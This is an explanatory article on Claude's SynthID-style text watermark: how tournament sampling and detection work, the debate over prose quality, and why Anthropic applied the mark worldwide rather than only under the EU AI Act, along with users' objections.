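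3. It draws candidates at random according to the model's own probabilities. A tournament of three rounds needs eight candidates, and a likely token such as "overcast" may take several of the eight places.
4. It pairs the candidates at random. In each pair, the token with the higher score goes through, and a random choice settles a tie.
5. The winners meet in the next round under the new scores. Claude writes the token that wins the last round.

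The seed then changes because the last four tokens have changed. "Overcast" may score 1 in this sentence and 0 in the next, so Claude has no permanent list of favoured words. Claude also won't start using strange words, because an obscure synonym such as "nubilous" has almost no chance of becoming a candidate, whatever its score.

Dathathri and colleagues generally used 30 rounds. A literal tournament of that size would need more than a billion candidates for every token, but software can calculate each token's probability of winning directly. On Gemma 7B, a small open model from Google, the watermark increased the time per token from 15.527 to 15.615 milliseconds (0.57%).

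### Why the probabilities stay the same on average

Choosing the higher-scoring token need not change how often the model uses each word. Goedecke's *AI text watermarking is not a big deal* gives the example of a model that prefers "overcast" to "grey" by 80% to 20%. With one round and two candidates, both are "overcast" 64% of the time, both are "grey" 4% of the time, and they differ the remaining 32% of the time. The scores matter only when the candidates differ. Each token scores 0 or 1 with equal probability, so there are four equally likely combinations of scores.

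| Score of "overcast" | Score of "grey" | Chance that Claude writes "overcast" | Chance that Claude writes "grey" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 80% | 20% |
| 0 | 0 | 80% | 20% |
| 1 | 0 | 96% | 4% |
| 0 | 1 | 64% | 36% |
| Average | | 80% | 20% |

"Overcast" gains 16 percentage points when it has the higher score and loses 16 when "grey" does, so on average the words keep the model's original probabilities.

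The same holds for any number of possible words. *Simultaneous Inference for Watermark Proportions in LLM-Generated Text* (2026) gives the formula for one round, which changes a token's probability from *p* to *p* × (1 + *g* − *r*), where *g* is the token's score and *r* is the combined probability of all tokens that score 1. Across all possible seeds, *g* and *r* both average one half, so they cancel out and leave *p*. Each round uses new scores, so the same argument applies to the next round. *Tracing Provenance and Detecting Tampering with Complementary LLM Watermarks* (2026) restates DeepMind's theorem to this effect and relies on it for a newer scheme.

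The theorem requires exactly two candidates in each match. SynthID-Text also has a version with larger matches, which leaves a stronger mark but changes the probabilities and lowers quality somewhat. Dathathri and colleagues call this version "distortionary" and the two-candidate version "non-distortionary". Google uses the non-distortionary version in Gemini. According to Blopig, Anthropic hasn't said which settings it chose, but its statement that the watermark changes only the source of the randomness would be wrong for the distortionary version.

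Preserving word probabilities only on average has a small drawback. If Anthropic keeps the same key, the software will calculate the same scores every time Claude writes the same four tokens. Suppose "overcast" scores 1 and "grey" scores 0 after "today was cold and". In the one-round example, Claude would then write "overcast" 96% of the time in that position, however often the user asked for a new answer. Goedecke's statement that a user would get "grey" 20% of the time with or without the watermark is true only across many different contexts.

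Dathathri and colleagues acknowledge that their standard settings make separate answers to the same prompt somewhat less varied. Most users would hardly notice this, but Blopig suggests measuring the loss of variety for scientific work in which researchers use a model to generate many candidates from one prompt and then rank them. Within a single answer, the software leaves a token unmarked if the four tokens before it have already occurred together, because repeated scores could otherwise send the model into a loop.

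### The confusion with green and red lists

Much of the argument about Claude's prose began with a description of a different kind of watermark. In Daring Fireball's *Anthropic’s ‘Watermark’ Text Adulteration in Claude Is a Perversion of Writing*, the technology writer John Gruber wrote that Claude would be a little more likely to choose words from a "green" list than from a "red" one. He correctly added that the lists change at every token, so Claude would not prefer a fixed set of words. But the method he described still favors the green words at each token, which SynthID-Text in its non-distortionary form does not do.

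Kirchenbauer and colleagues proposed a green-list scheme of this kind in 2023. Before each token, the software divides the vocabulary in two and raises the weight of every green word. If it multiplies that weight by five in the example with "overcast" and "grey", "overcast" has a 95% chance when it alone is green, a 44% chance when only "grey" is green, and its usual 80% in the other two cases, for an average of about 75%. On average, the scheme therefore shifts probability from more likely words to less likely ones, and a larger multiplier shifts more.

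SynthID-Text is easy to confuse with the green-list method because a token with a score of 1 is in effect a green word. *Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Text Content* (Puccetti, 2026), a study for the European Commission, also describes SynthID-Text as using several red and green lists at once. Google writes on its web page, which Gruber quotes, that the method "adjusts these probability scores", and readers can easily take this to mean that it slightly raises the probability of certain words. A commenter on Aaronson's blog traced Gruber's account to an interactive explainer by James Padolsey that mainly demonstrates the green-list method.

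### How the detector works

The detector needs the key to check a text, but not the prompt or the model. It divides the text into tokens, uses the tokens just before each position to recalculate the seed, and finds the score of the token that follows. In unmarked text, these scores behave like coin tosses, so they average about 0.50. The average is higher in marked text because higher-scoring tokens won more of the matches.

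This example uses a single round, so its numbers are not Claude's. When both candidates at a position are the same token, the score is 0 or 1 with equal probability and averages 0.50. When they differ, the winner scores 1 unless both candidates score 0, so the average is 0.75. If the candidates differ at 40% of positions, the expected mean score for the text is 0.6 × 0.50 + 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.60.

A mean score of 0.60 is stronger evidence of a watermark in a long text than in a short one, because the mean score of an unmarked text varies by chance, with a standard deviation of 0.5 divided by the square root of the number of tokens. The table compares three texts. Its last column assumes the operator sets the threshold so that 1% of unmarked texts are wrongly flagged.

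| Positions where the candidates differ | Tokens | Expected mean score | Standard deviations above 0.50 | Unmarked texts that score at least as high | Marked texts that the detector catches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 200 | 0.60 | 2.8 | About 1 in 350 | About 70% |
| 40% | 400 | 0.60 | 4.0 | About 1 in 25,000 | About 95% |
| 10% | 200 | 0.525 | 0.7 | About 1 in 4 | About 5% |

A single word can't show that a text is watermarked, since half of all words score 1 by chance. Evidence builds up slowly with length, and a text has to be four times as long for its expected score to be twice as many standard deviations above 0.50. A text needs to be much longer still if the model had little choice of words. The text in the last row would need 6,400 tokens, or nearly 5,000 words, to reach the 4.0 standard deviations that the text in the second row reaches with 400 tokens.

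A 1% false-positive rate is common in research, but it may be much too high for a detector that checks millions of texts. Puccetti notes that a busy provider may want fewer than one false positive in a million. In the illustration, a text in which 40% of the candidates differ would need about 560 tokens for its expected score to reach the threshold for that rate.

More rounds make detection easier. With 30 rounds, a 200-token text supplies 6,000 scores instead of 200, which reduces the chance variation by a factor of about five and a half. But each further round adds less, because the remaining candidates become more alike. In the "overcast" example, the two candidates in a match differ 32% of the time in the first round and about 29% in the second. *More Haste, Less Speed* (2026) proves that this decline affects every layered watermark that leaves the average probabilities unchanged. It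 proposes making each round weaker, which leaves more choice for later rounds, and reports that this improves detection.

A plain average is the simplest way to combine the scores. Dathathri and colleagues got better results from a detector trained on marked and unmarked texts, and they also let it give no answer in doubtful cases. *TextSeal* (2026), which compares a newer watermark with SynthID-Text, uses a standard statistical test instead. It argues that a trained detector depends on the texts in its training set, and that a false positive can amount to a wrongful accusation. Anthropic hasn't disclosed which type of detector it uses.

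Real texts can also violate the assumption that unmarked scores are independent coin tosses. Blopig gives the example of tables, citation lists and standard descriptions of methods, which repeat short sequences of tokens. Each repetition produces the same seed and the same scores, so the detector may count one coincidence several times. It can avoid this by counting each sequence only once. Blopig asks whether Anthropic does so, and how many false positives its detector produces on real scientific writing.

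### Facts, code and edited text

The third row of the table shows a case where the model has little choice. After "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia", almost every candidate will be "Mathematica". That token then wins whatever its score, so the position adds nothing to the watermark. Anthropic says that the watermark isn't applied in such cases. SynthID-Text doesn't need a separate step to detect facts and turn the watermark off, because a tournament between identical candidates has no effect.

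How well programming code carries the watermark is more disputed. Anthropic says that code generally carries less of it than other text because a different term could break the program, though comments leave more choice. Blopig calls the mark nearly absent from code. Aaronson thinks that most code leaves plenty of room for it, since programmers can choose variable names, spacing and the order of terms in a sum. A reader of his blog replied that models copy the conventions of the project they are working on and that automatic formatting removes much of the remaining variety. Nobody in this exchange offered measurements. The dispute has little bearing on Anthropic's legal duty, because the Commission doesn't require a mark in source code.

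Proofreading also leaves a weak mark because the detector scores the whole text, including the words Claude didn't change. If Claude changes 50 tokens in a person's 1,000-token essay, the other 950 score at random. Even if the 50 changes carried as strong a mark as the 40% text in the illustration, the essay's expected score would be only 0.3 standard deviations above that of an unmarked text. Claude's translations carry the full watermark, even where the Act exempts them from marking, because Claude chooses every word. A positive result therefore shows at most that Claude probably processed the text, and doesn't show whose ideas are in it.

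Later rewriting dilutes the mark in the same way. If somebody replaces half the words in the 400-token text, its expected score falls from 0.60 to about 0.55, which is 2.0 standard deviations above 0.50 instead of 4.0. Inserting a sentence doesn't stop the detector from scoring the rest of the text, because the detector needs only the few preceding tokens to recalculate each seed.

Some languages might also offer less choice of words than others. In a follow-up blog post, Gruber passed on a translator's suggestion that English is easier to watermark because it has so many near-synonyms. However, Dathathri and colleagues report that SynthID-Text performed consistently across the languages they tested.

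The strength of the watermark also depends on the model. Larger and more advanced models tend to concentrate probability on fewer possible next words, according to Dathathri and colleagues, and training on human feedback can narrow the choice further. The researchers measured detection on models with two to seven billion parameters, which are very small by current standards. Claude's text may therefore carry a weaker watermark per word than the text from those models, and only tests on Claude could show how much weaker.

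The published method works with nearly all randomness settings, but Anthropic warns of unreliable watermarks in six older models at non-default settings. The problem may therefore come from how Anthropic added the watermark to those models.

### Evidence on the quality of the text

The largest test of quality took place in Gemini. Google sent a random share of users' queries to a version with the watermark and an equal number to a version without it. Users could rate any response thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Dathathri and colleagues analysed about 20 million responses and calculated each kind of rating as a share of all ratings. The thumbs-up rate was 0.01% higher with the watermark and the thumbs-down rate was 0.02% lower. Neither difference was statistically significant.

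The researchers also ran a smaller, controlled study in which Gemma 7B answered 3,000 questions that call for several sentences of explanation, with and without the watermark. Raters compared the answers side by side and showed no significant preference on grammar and coherence, relevance, correctness, helpfulness or overall quality. Automated tests of the models' abilities showed no significant difference either.

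For Claude itself, the only evidence is Anthropic's statement that internal testing showed the watermark had no effect on the content, creativity or readability of the model's text. The company gave no numbers and didn't describe the tests.

### The argument about word choice

Gruber mainly objects that no two synonyms mean quite the same thing. He considers "He leaped at the chance" and "He jumped at the opportunity" different sentences, and he wants a model to choose the best words every time. In his view, a watermark must sometimes lead the model to a worse word, so it makes the text worse "by definition". He also dismisses Google's ratings, arguing that a user who reads that somebody's favourite fruits are mango and bananas won't click the thumbs-down button just because "pineapple" would have been better.

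404 Media's *Anthropic’s Text Watermarking Proves AI Companies Do Not Care at All* similarly complains that the people who rated the Gemini responses were chatbot users rather than people with a particular interest in writing. It also objects that, in a pair of answers from Google's study, a random process rather than a writer's intention decided between "respiratory failure" and "cessation of breathing". The article concedes, though, that its objection may be to AI-generated text altogether rather than to the watermark.

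Aaronson replied that Gruber didn't understand how language models choose their words. The model produces only a "cloud of probabilities" until the software draws one version from it, so there is no original text for the watermark to spoil. Goedecke makes the same point with his 80/20 example. The critics compare a watermarked model that writes "grey" with an unmarked one that always writes "overcast", but the unmarked model would sometimes have written "grey" too. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz thinks the critics' intuition is good but wrong here. He writes that if a model always gave the same answer to the same prompt, watermarking would make its text at least slightly worse.

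In Daring Fireball's *Follow-Up Thoughts on Watermarking Schemes for AI-Generated Text* (2026), Gruber accepted that models choose words at random and write better prose as a result. But he argued that a watermark's randomness probably does some harm because, unlike the usual randomness, it isn't there to improve the text. He called it possible but "highly unlikely" that watermarking leaves quality intact, and asked for examples to prove that it does.

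The mathematics supports Aaronson on this point. Numbers from an ordinary random number generator help only because they spread the model's choices according to its probabilities, and numbers calculated from a key do this equally well. Individual examples can't settle the matter, because two answers to the same question would differ in wording even without a watermark. One might say "respiratory failure" and the other "cessation of breathing". A useful test has to compare large numbers of texts, as Google's did.

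Gruber and 404 Media are right, however, that Google's tests were crude. Thumbs-up ratings can rule out a decline that annoys users, but not a slight loss of precision, and the raters in the controlled study didn't judge style itself. The proof that the average probabilities don't change is stronger evidence because it covers every property of the text, including those that no rater would notice. The proof applies to Claude only if Anthropic uses the non-distortionary version. Anthropic could remove most of the remaining doubt by publishing its settings and test results.

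SynthID-Text preserves the model's preference for one word over another, whether that preference is 51% or 99%, and doesn't assess whether the choice matters. Anthropic also invited some of the criticism by writing that the choice between "overcast" and "grey" usually "doesn't matter much to the reader", which 404 Media took to mean that the algorithm treats the two words as interchangeable. Gruber separately objects to the secrecy of the key, and says this objection would stand even if the prose were unharmed.

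### The Commission's study of marking techniques

In May 2026 the Commission published the study by Giovanni Puccetti, a researcher at Italy's National Research Council. He had completed the manuscript in January, while the transparency code was still in draft. The study doesn't represent the Commission's official view, and Puccetti stresses that nobody else has verified his ratings. He compared five approaches to marking and detecting AI text on several five-point scales. The table shows his ratings for three of the approaches, converted to numbers, with 5 the best.

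| Property | Watermarks | Signed metadata | Stored copies of all output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells AI text from human text | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| Works on short texts | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| Strength of the theory and testing behind it | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Survives editing | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Works across subjects and styles | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| Hard for outsiders to imitate | 4 | 5 | 4 |

The other two approaches scored 3 on every property. One is software that looks for typical features of AI writing, and the other is a mark built into the model's parameters, which is the main option for models that anyone can download.

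Metadata scores highest, but only for files that still have it. Stored copies do slightly better than watermarks overall, but Puccetti considers them incompatible with users' right under EU data-protection law to have their conversations deleted.

Puccetti concludes that no single approach meets all the requirements of Article 50. One reason is that a watermark that survives substantial editing can be misused. Somebody can change a few words of a harmless text to make it offensive, and a detector will still attribute it to the provider. A digital signature prevents this because any change to the text invalidates it, but that also means it can't identify lightly edited text. Combining the two only partly helps, because somebody can remove the signature and then alter the text.

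He nevertheless recommends combining watermarks with metadata for general-purpose systems, as the final code requires wherever the format allows it. He also finds that none of the approaches significantly lowers text quality. This agrees with Google's results, but it is a judgement about published research as a whole, not a test of Claude.

Puccetti's study suggests that watermarks can be detected in texts shorter than the code's limit of 200 tokens. He reports that the performance of most techniques drops sharply below 30 to 50 words, and he cites a test in which a scheme related to Aaronson's worked with as few as 35 tokens. These findings are compatible with the code's limit, because the 35-token result depended heavily on how much choice the model had, and a general rule also has to work for factual prose, where the model has less choice.

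Puccetti found that none of the approaches can work across companies until providers agree on how to run detection. He proposes, among other options, a central service run by a trusted authority. A reader would submit a text, and the service would check it for signed metadata. If it found none, it would send the text to each participating provider's detector, which would let providers keep their keys secret.

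## Why the watermark was not limited to the EU

Anthropic explained its decision in a single sentence of its 14 August post, writing that it was applying the watermark globally "at launch" because it didn't yet have "a durable way to scope it by region". It added that it would keep evaluating different approaches and share any updates.

Anthropic didn't argue in that post that people outside Europe should get watermarked text, or promise to keep marking their text. It also seems to have assumed that a regional watermark would be lawful. If it had believed the AI Act required it to mark everything Claude writes for users anywhere, it would have had no reason to look for a way to mark less.

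No regional version had appeared by early December. On 3 December, Anthropic's help-centre article still promised marks on output from supported models "wherever Claude is offered, worldwide", and mentioned no exception for any country. *AI Is Watermarking Its Own Words*, a commentary by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, said more bluntly that Anthropic could not limit the feature by region for now. That paraphrase omits the word "durable", which suggests that Anthropic could have limited the watermark in some way but didn't expect the method to last.

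### Switching the watermark on and off

Sebastian Raschka, who writes about how language models work, was confused by the idea that EU rules forced Anthropic to watermark everyone's text. The watermark works while the model generates text and needs no retraining or separate model, so he asked why Anthropic couldn't use it only for EU users.

He is right about the mechanism, because the watermark affects only the random draw that picks each token. A server could attach a yes-or-no flag to each request, and the software would calculate its random numbers from the secret key if the flag were on or take them from an ordinary generator if it were off. The same model would serve both groups of users. Google did much the same in its Gemini experiment, sending some queries to a watermarked version and others to an unmarked one. Developers who use the older Claude models can already change the temperature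 for each request, so Anthropic's software has long accepted per-request instructions about the draw.

Anthropic says it applies the watermark "at the model level." This more likely means that the watermark covers every Claude product than that it is fixed in the model's parameters, because the watermark changes only the source of the randomness.

The November rollout also showed that Anthropic could turn the watermark on for one model or one cloud platform at a time. Amazon's Bedrock, for example, was due to get it a week after the other platforms. Switching it for each user would require much finer control, and Anthropic hasn't disclosed whether its systems can do that. However, OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* (2026) describes an EU-only default, which shows that a large provider can limit a text watermark by region, at least roughly.

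The server has to decide whether to use the watermark before Claude writes the first word, because the mark consists of the word choices themselves. Better engineering wouldn't remove this limit. To add the mark to a finished text, Anthropic would need Claude to write it again in different words. By contrast, software could attach a Content Credential to a finished file when somebody in the EU downloads it. For text, Anthropic has to rely on whatever it knows about the user when the request arrives.

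### Finding out where the user is

The easiest clue to a user's location is the network address. Every request over the internet comes with the numeric address of the device or server that sent it, and commercial databases match those addresses to countries. This works even for people who use Claude for free. But the address shows only where the connection seems to come from. A virtual private network (VPN) sends a user's traffic through another server, so a student in Munich who wants unmarked text could pick a server in Zurich, outside the EU. Many errors would also be accidental. Some companies send the traffic of all their offices through one country, and a phone abroad often keeps an address from its home network. Travellers might get marked text in Berlin and unmarked text in New York, perhaps in the same conversation.

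A billing country is more stable and harder to fake, because a bank or card company verifies it. But it shows where the payer is, and the payer may not be the person using Claude. For example, a New York company may pay for its staff in Munich. Free users have no billing country.

Anthropic could instead let users or their employers choose a country in the account settings. The choice would still apply when a user travelled, but anyone who disliked the watermark could avoid it by choosing a country outside the EU, such as Canada. Technology companies already offer a similar choice for data storage. OpenAI, for example, lets eligible API customers select Europe as the region for a project, and then handles the project's requests there. This setting determines where OpenAI processes data, which may have little to do with where people will read the output. A Canadian firm may choose Europe for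 confidentiality, while a Spanish firm may leave the setting alone. OpenAI also introduced the option only for new projects, so a watermark that depended on it would have missed European customers' existing projects.

Identity checks would be harder to evade than a setting. The news site Techzine reported that Anthropic may require consumers to verify their identity, partly because such checks can stop people from using shared accounts to evade export restrictions. But the policy doesn't apply to business customers who use the Team plan, the Enterprise plan or the API. A passport also shows nationality rather than residence, so it wouldn't show that an Italian citizen lives in Boston.

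Limiting the watermark to the EU would be hardest on the API. If a retailer in Virginia runs a shopping assistant on Claude and a customer in Lyon uses it, Anthropic receives the request from the retailer's server, under the retailer's account, so both the IP address and the billing country point to the United States. Only the retailer can find out where the customer is, and Anthropic would have to rely on the retailer to report it.

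OpenAI's API works on a simple version of this principle. *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the watermark is off by default, but API customers in any country can turn it on for selected models. Customers may leave it off because they forget, misunderstand the law or prefer unmarked text. The method still makes legal sense, because a retailer that offers its own branded assistant in the EU is the assistant's provider under the Act and must ensure that its output is marked. Anthropic can't pass this decision on to customers for the Claude apps, because it is their provider.

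A business that rents Claude through Amazon, Google or Microsoft has its account with that company, which may be the only one that knows its address and billing details. The location of the data centre is a poor guide to where the customer is, because customers often choose a data centre for speed, price or spare capacity. A regional watermark would therefore require each cloud company to pass on a reliable location signal with every request, or to decide for itself when to apply the watermark. OpenAI hadn't finished this work either when it announced its watermark, and Rijo reports that it was still working with its cloud partners.

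The table applies the two signals that Anthropic could most easily collect to six situations.

| Situation | Network address | Billing country | Text used in the EU? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A Berlin resident writes to a neighbour | Germany | Germany | Yes |
| The same person, in Tokyo, writes to a colleague in Berlin | Japan | Germany | Yes |
| A New York company's employee in Munich writes for the local office | Germany | United States | Yes |
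| A Boston resident with a VPN server in Amsterdam writes to a local friend | Netherlands | United States | No |
| A shopper in Lyon uses the Virginia retailer's assistant | United States | United States | Yes |
| A consultant in Chicago writes a report for a client in Berlin | United States | United States | Yes |

A provider could combine the signals and mark a text if either pointed to the EU. It would have good reason to do so, because leaving a text unmarked in the EU might lead to a fine, while marking one in Boston breaks no EU rule. This would cover the traveller in Tokyo and the employee in Munich, but it would also mark the letter in Boston. It would still miss the shopper in Lyon unless the retailer declared where its customers were. It would also miss the report from Chicago, however accurate the location data, because the consultant really is in Chicago.

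### Text that crosses a border

The report from Chicago matters because the Act also covers output "used in the Union". Someone made this point in reply to Raschka, arguing that Anthropic can't know, when Claude writes a text, where it will end up, so the only reliable way to comply is to mark everything.

Raschka found such a rule very strict. He compared it to barring a drug company from making a medicine for American patients because somebody could export it to the EU, where regulators haven't approved it. He thought the exporter should be liable in that case, not the manufacturer.

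The Commission had already moved partway towards his position with its view that incidental or unforeseeable use in the EU isn't enough to bring a foreign provider under the Act. The law firm Mishcon de Reya listed this as a key addition to the final guidelines, and Faegre Drinker (2026) listed it among the commercially significant changes from the May draft for American organisations. The Commission's view doesn't directly help Anthropic, which offers Claude in the EU. But it would be odd if a stray e-mail from Chicago created a duty for a company with European customers but not for one without them.

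Raschka's comparison works better as an argument about what the law should be than about what it is. The Act has an explicit rule on output used in the EU, and the Commission has narrowed that rule without removing it. A drug company also packs its medicine separately for each market, so it knows which boxes it made for American patients, whereas Claude may write a single text for readers in several places. If colleagues in Dublin and Denver share a Slack channel and one asks Claude a question there, both read the same answer, so Anthropic cannot mark it only for the reader in Dublin.

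The guidelines do not settle whether a provider must allow for use that it can foresee in general but not in particular cases. Anthropic can predict that some of its American customers will send Claude's text to Europe, since they include exporters, consultants and companies with European offices, but not which texts they will send. A regulator could call this foreseeable use and expect Anthropic to allow for it. Anthropic could reply that nobody can foresee where a given paragraph will end up, and that its duty therefore ends with its European customers. Watermarking all of Claude's text avoids this dispute.

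### The cost of two versions

The UNU commentary calls the likely reason "operational rather than principled", because Anthropic would otherwise have to build and test a system for detecting users' regions just for the EU, which is more complicated and expensive than offering one version to everyone.

The commentator infers that Anthropic applied the watermark worldwide to avoid the work of limiting it to the EU, but Anthropic hasn't confirmed this. To limit it, Anthropic would have to write the software and check that the right users were getting the watermark on every product and cloud platform. It would also have to explain to an international company why the same request produced marked text in Paris and unmarked text in Toronto. If a regulator asked about a text without a watermark, Anthropic would need records to show why its system had treated the user as outside the EU.

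A regional version would also bring few benefits if Anthropic is right that the watermark doesn't affect quality or price. American users would then lose nothing by having their text marked, so Anthropic would have paid for a complicated system mainly to please customers who dislike the idea of a watermark.

Customer demand for a single compliant product is a weaker commercial explanation, because it can explain why Anthropic would offer the watermark outside the EU but not why Anthropic made it compulsory there. A company with offices in Paris and Toronto may well want the same watermark in both, and so may a software firm that sells one product on both sides of the Atlantic. But a watermark that any customer could turn on, like the one in OpenAI's API, would suit them just as well. Anthropic instead requires the watermark even for businesses with no European customers.

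### What "durable" most plausibly means

Anthropic hasn't explained what it meant by a "durable" method, so any reading of the word is an inference. The word is unlikely to refer to turning the watermark on or off for individual requests, because a switch would keep working once engineers had built it. It also doesn't fit the cost of two versions very well, since a company mainly worried about cost would more naturally have called a regional watermark complicated or impractical.

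Limiting the watermark to the EU would require deciding which text counts as European, which is difficult. A rule based on network addresses would fail when people travelled or used a VPN. A rule that worked in the Claude apps wouldn't work for the API, where Anthropic often doesn't know who the final user is, and applying it on cloud platforms would depend on other companies. Anthropic might also have to replace any of these rules if the AI Office or a court interpreted "used in the Union" broadly.

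The most plausible explanation is therefore that Anthropic had no rule for identifying European text that it trusted to work across all its products and to remain valid under later interpretations of the Act. The legal doubt makes the technical weakness much more serious. If the marking requirement clearly depended only on where a customer lives, Anthropic could use the billing country or an account setting and accept a few mistakes, particularly as the Act requires marking only as far as is technically feasible. But where a text is used depends on its readers, and Anthropic can't identify them from any of the available signals.

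It is also possible that Anthropic chose the word without much thought and simply meant that it had nothing ready in time.

### Deadlines, other laws and transparency

The words "at launch" and "yet" suggest that time was short, and the final code and the Commission's guidelines did both appear in the last eight weeks before the duty began. Anthropic had promised that every model launched from 2 August would have the watermark from its first day, so it couldn't release a new model until a watermark worked. A worldwide watermark was the quickest version to build because it didn't require working out anyone's location.

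The deadline explains why Anthropic began watermarking worldwide better than it explains why the company continued. Between September and early December, Anthropic extended the watermark to its older models and to the cloud platforms, but announced nothing about regions. It may have put the older models first because their transition period ended on 2 December. If so, it would have had little time to build a regional version before then, and the help-centre article of 3 December was published too soon afterwards to show whether its priorities have changed.

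Barnes & Thornburg concluded that California's AI Transparency Act isn't the law behind Claude's text watermark, because the Act covers only images, video and audio. The Act took effect in the same week as the EU duty and applies to generative AI systems that are publicly accessible in California and have more than a million monthly visitors or users, wherever those users are.

Of the possible explanations, Anthropic's public support for transparency has the least evidence. In the help-centre article, Anthropic writes that knowing the origin of a text or file can help people put it in context, but it gives this as a reason for marking content in general, not for marking it worldwide. The reason does apply equally outside the EU, and a worldwide watermark also helps European readers, since much of what they read comes from elsewhere.

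Anthropic's policy on the detector also suggests that informing readers everywhere was not its reason for applying the watermark worldwide. Among civil society groups, for example, only those from the EU may apply for access. If Anthropic had wanted to inform readers everywhere, it would probably have invited such groups from other countries too. It would also have had little reason to keep looking for a way to limit the watermark by region.

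## Objections to marking every user's text, and the replies

Anthropic marks text worldwide, so its announcement affected every Claude user, including people who had never done business in Europe. Objections spread within a day, well before Anthropic had explained how the watermark worked.

### The reaction in August

Anthropic updated its help-centre article on Monday, 10 August. Slashdot's digest of the press coverage, *Anthropic Criticized For Adding Watermarks to Text that Claude Generates*, cited a Forbes report of a "firestorm on X", with users panicking that AI-assisted writing would now bear a permanent "scarlet letter". The phrase comes from Nathaniel Hawthorne's novel, in which a woman has to wear a red A as punishment for adultery. Users who repeated the phrase feared that a mark meant to inform readers would be treated as a sign of guilt. Anthropic published its explanatory post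 that Friday.

Most accounts of cancelled subscriptions come from a single Business Insider article published the same Friday, which reported that dozens of people had posted on X that they had cancelled because of the watermark. Subscription Insider's *Claude Users Cancel Paid Subscriptions Over New AI Watermark* (2026) adds that Business Insider spoke to four users who said they had cancelled, some of whom shared confirmations. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic水印计划引发争议 Claude用户取消订阅、考虑中国模型* (2026), a longer summary in Chinese, names five former subscribers. One of them, a software engineer in Montenegro, had left in July because of declining quality and limited access to the top models. He said the watermark only confirmed his decision.

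This evidence is thin. Anthropic already had 300,000 business customers in September 2025, besides its individual subscribers. It told Business Insider that cancellations had not risen since the announcement, but it gave no figures and had an obvious interest in saying so. Gizmodo's *Anthropic Explains Its Watermark System as Some Claude Users Loudly Revolt* suggested that the cancellations might be a blip, because people regularly announce on X that they are leaving an AI company, and some of those leaving Claude also cited an unrelated newspaper story. Monash Lens' *It's not cheating, it's quiet efficiency* went beyond the evidence in stating that "many" users had cancelled. No Claude model was producing watermarked text yet, so those who left were acting on what they expected.

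Some people welcomed the watermark. Aadit Sheth, who co-founded a firm that advises executives on communication, wrote on X that readers should be able to tell whether words reflect a person's own thinking. Several Slashdot commenters were pleased that teachers and publishers might now catch people who passed off Claude's work as their own.

### Text that Claude only edited

Many objectors use Claude to improve their own writing. Richard Echols, an AI consultant in Georgia, cancelled partly because he feared a mark on business documents he had drafted and Claude had only revised. Arturo Villarroya, who works in public policy, worried about text in which Claude had only checked spelling or corrected references.

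The AI Act exempts standard editing, and Stan (2026) argued in *An AI-written article needs no label. Your proofread email gets one* that Anthropic was marking it anyway. Stan wrote that a watermark applied in the model can't distinguish a full draft from a corrected comma. Stan also found it strange that a newspaper may publish an article written entirely by AI without a label while a proofread email gets a mark. But the newspaper is exempt only from the visible label, and an article that Claude wrote has the watermark too.

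Anthropic partly caused the alarm by warning in its help-centre article that proofread text can carry a mark, which Axios and others repeated. In its post four days later, Anthropic explained that the watermark applies only to words Claude chooses, and that a few corrections to grammar and punctuation might be too few to be detectable. The radio host Erick Erickson had complained that his own writing would be watermarked as Claude's work because he now used Claude for proofreading. Oren Etzioni, a computer scientist, replied in GeekWire that Erickson's writing could avoid the watermark if Claude only fixed the punctuation, because Claude would then have to reproduce his words.

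His risk of being flagged depends on how much Claude changes and how long the text is. The table shows how often the detector would flag a person's text after Claude had replaced some of the words. It uses the same simplified one-round watermark as the earlier calculations, with a detector that wrongly flags 1% of unmarked texts.

| Share of words Claude chose | Essay of 1,000 tokens | Report of 10,000 tokens | Novel of 100,000 tokens |
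|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | About 1% | About 2% | About 5% |
| 5% | About 2% | About 9% | About 80% |
| 20% | About 14% | About 95% | Over 99% |
| 50% | About 80% | Over 99% | Over 99% |

If Claude changes one word in twenty, an essay is hardly more likely to be flagged than one Claude didn't edit. The same rate of changes in a novel would usually set off the detector, because the small effect adds up over tens of thousands of words. ArentFox Schiff asked whether detection would give a reliable picture of a novelist who wrote every word and then had an AI edit the book, and answered "We do not know." On these assumptions, the picture might well be unreliable. A real detector with many rounds could pick up even lighter editing, so Anthropic's reassurance is sound for a proofread email but not for a book.

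Marking translations is harder for Anthropic to defend, because they carry the full watermark even though the Commission exempts them. Vladislav Rajtmajer, a freelance developer in the Czech Republic, uses AI to translate and to review code, and feared that a mark on work he delivered to clients could trigger contract penalties. Similarly, if a researcher drafts a paper in Korean and has Claude translate it into English, the findings and the argument are the researcher's, but the detector would give much the same result if Claude had made up the whole paper.

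Anthropic could lawfully leave translations unmarked. But it would have to recognise them before Claude started writing, and many people ask for a translation and a rewrite in the same message. An exception would also make the watermark easy to avoid, since a student could have Claude write an essay in Spanish and then ask for an unmarked English translation. Anthropic hasn't given this loophole as its reason for marking translations, but any provider that exempted them would have to deal with it.

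Some complaints about edited work are about visible credits, which anyone can read and delete, rather than watermarks. One Slashdot reader had built software with his own AI tool and asked Claude only to do some testing, then found notes crediting Claude as creator or co-author, which he called watermarking. He had found about a dozen such notes over the past year, so they began long before Anthropic's announcement.

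### No off switch

Claude's users can't decline the watermark. *No way to opt out*, a Rands in Repose post by a subscriber to the expensive Claude Max plan, complains that Anthropic changed Claude without announcing it and left customers to deal with the consequences. The blogger planned to keep Claude's text out of all his projects and was preparing to cancel his subscription. Search Engine Journal noted in August that Anthropic's help page mentioned no way to opt out, and the page still mentioned none in early December.

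Some people want to be able to switch the watermark off because they would rather not reveal that they used AI. Anthropic doesn't answer this objection directly. It says that the watermark makes Claude no worse, slower or more expensive, which could be a reason not to offer a switch but doesn't address their wish for privacy.

Within the EU, a better answer is that the law requires Anthropic to ensure its apps' output is marked, which it could hardly do if every user could turn the mark off. The people with the most to hide would also be the first to turn it off. The legal answer fails outside the EU, because the Act doesn't stop Anthropic from offering a choice there. Gizmodo quoted an X user who asked why a non-EU citizen should have to watermark work made with a paid subscription. Anthropic has replied only that it can't yet separate the regions durably.

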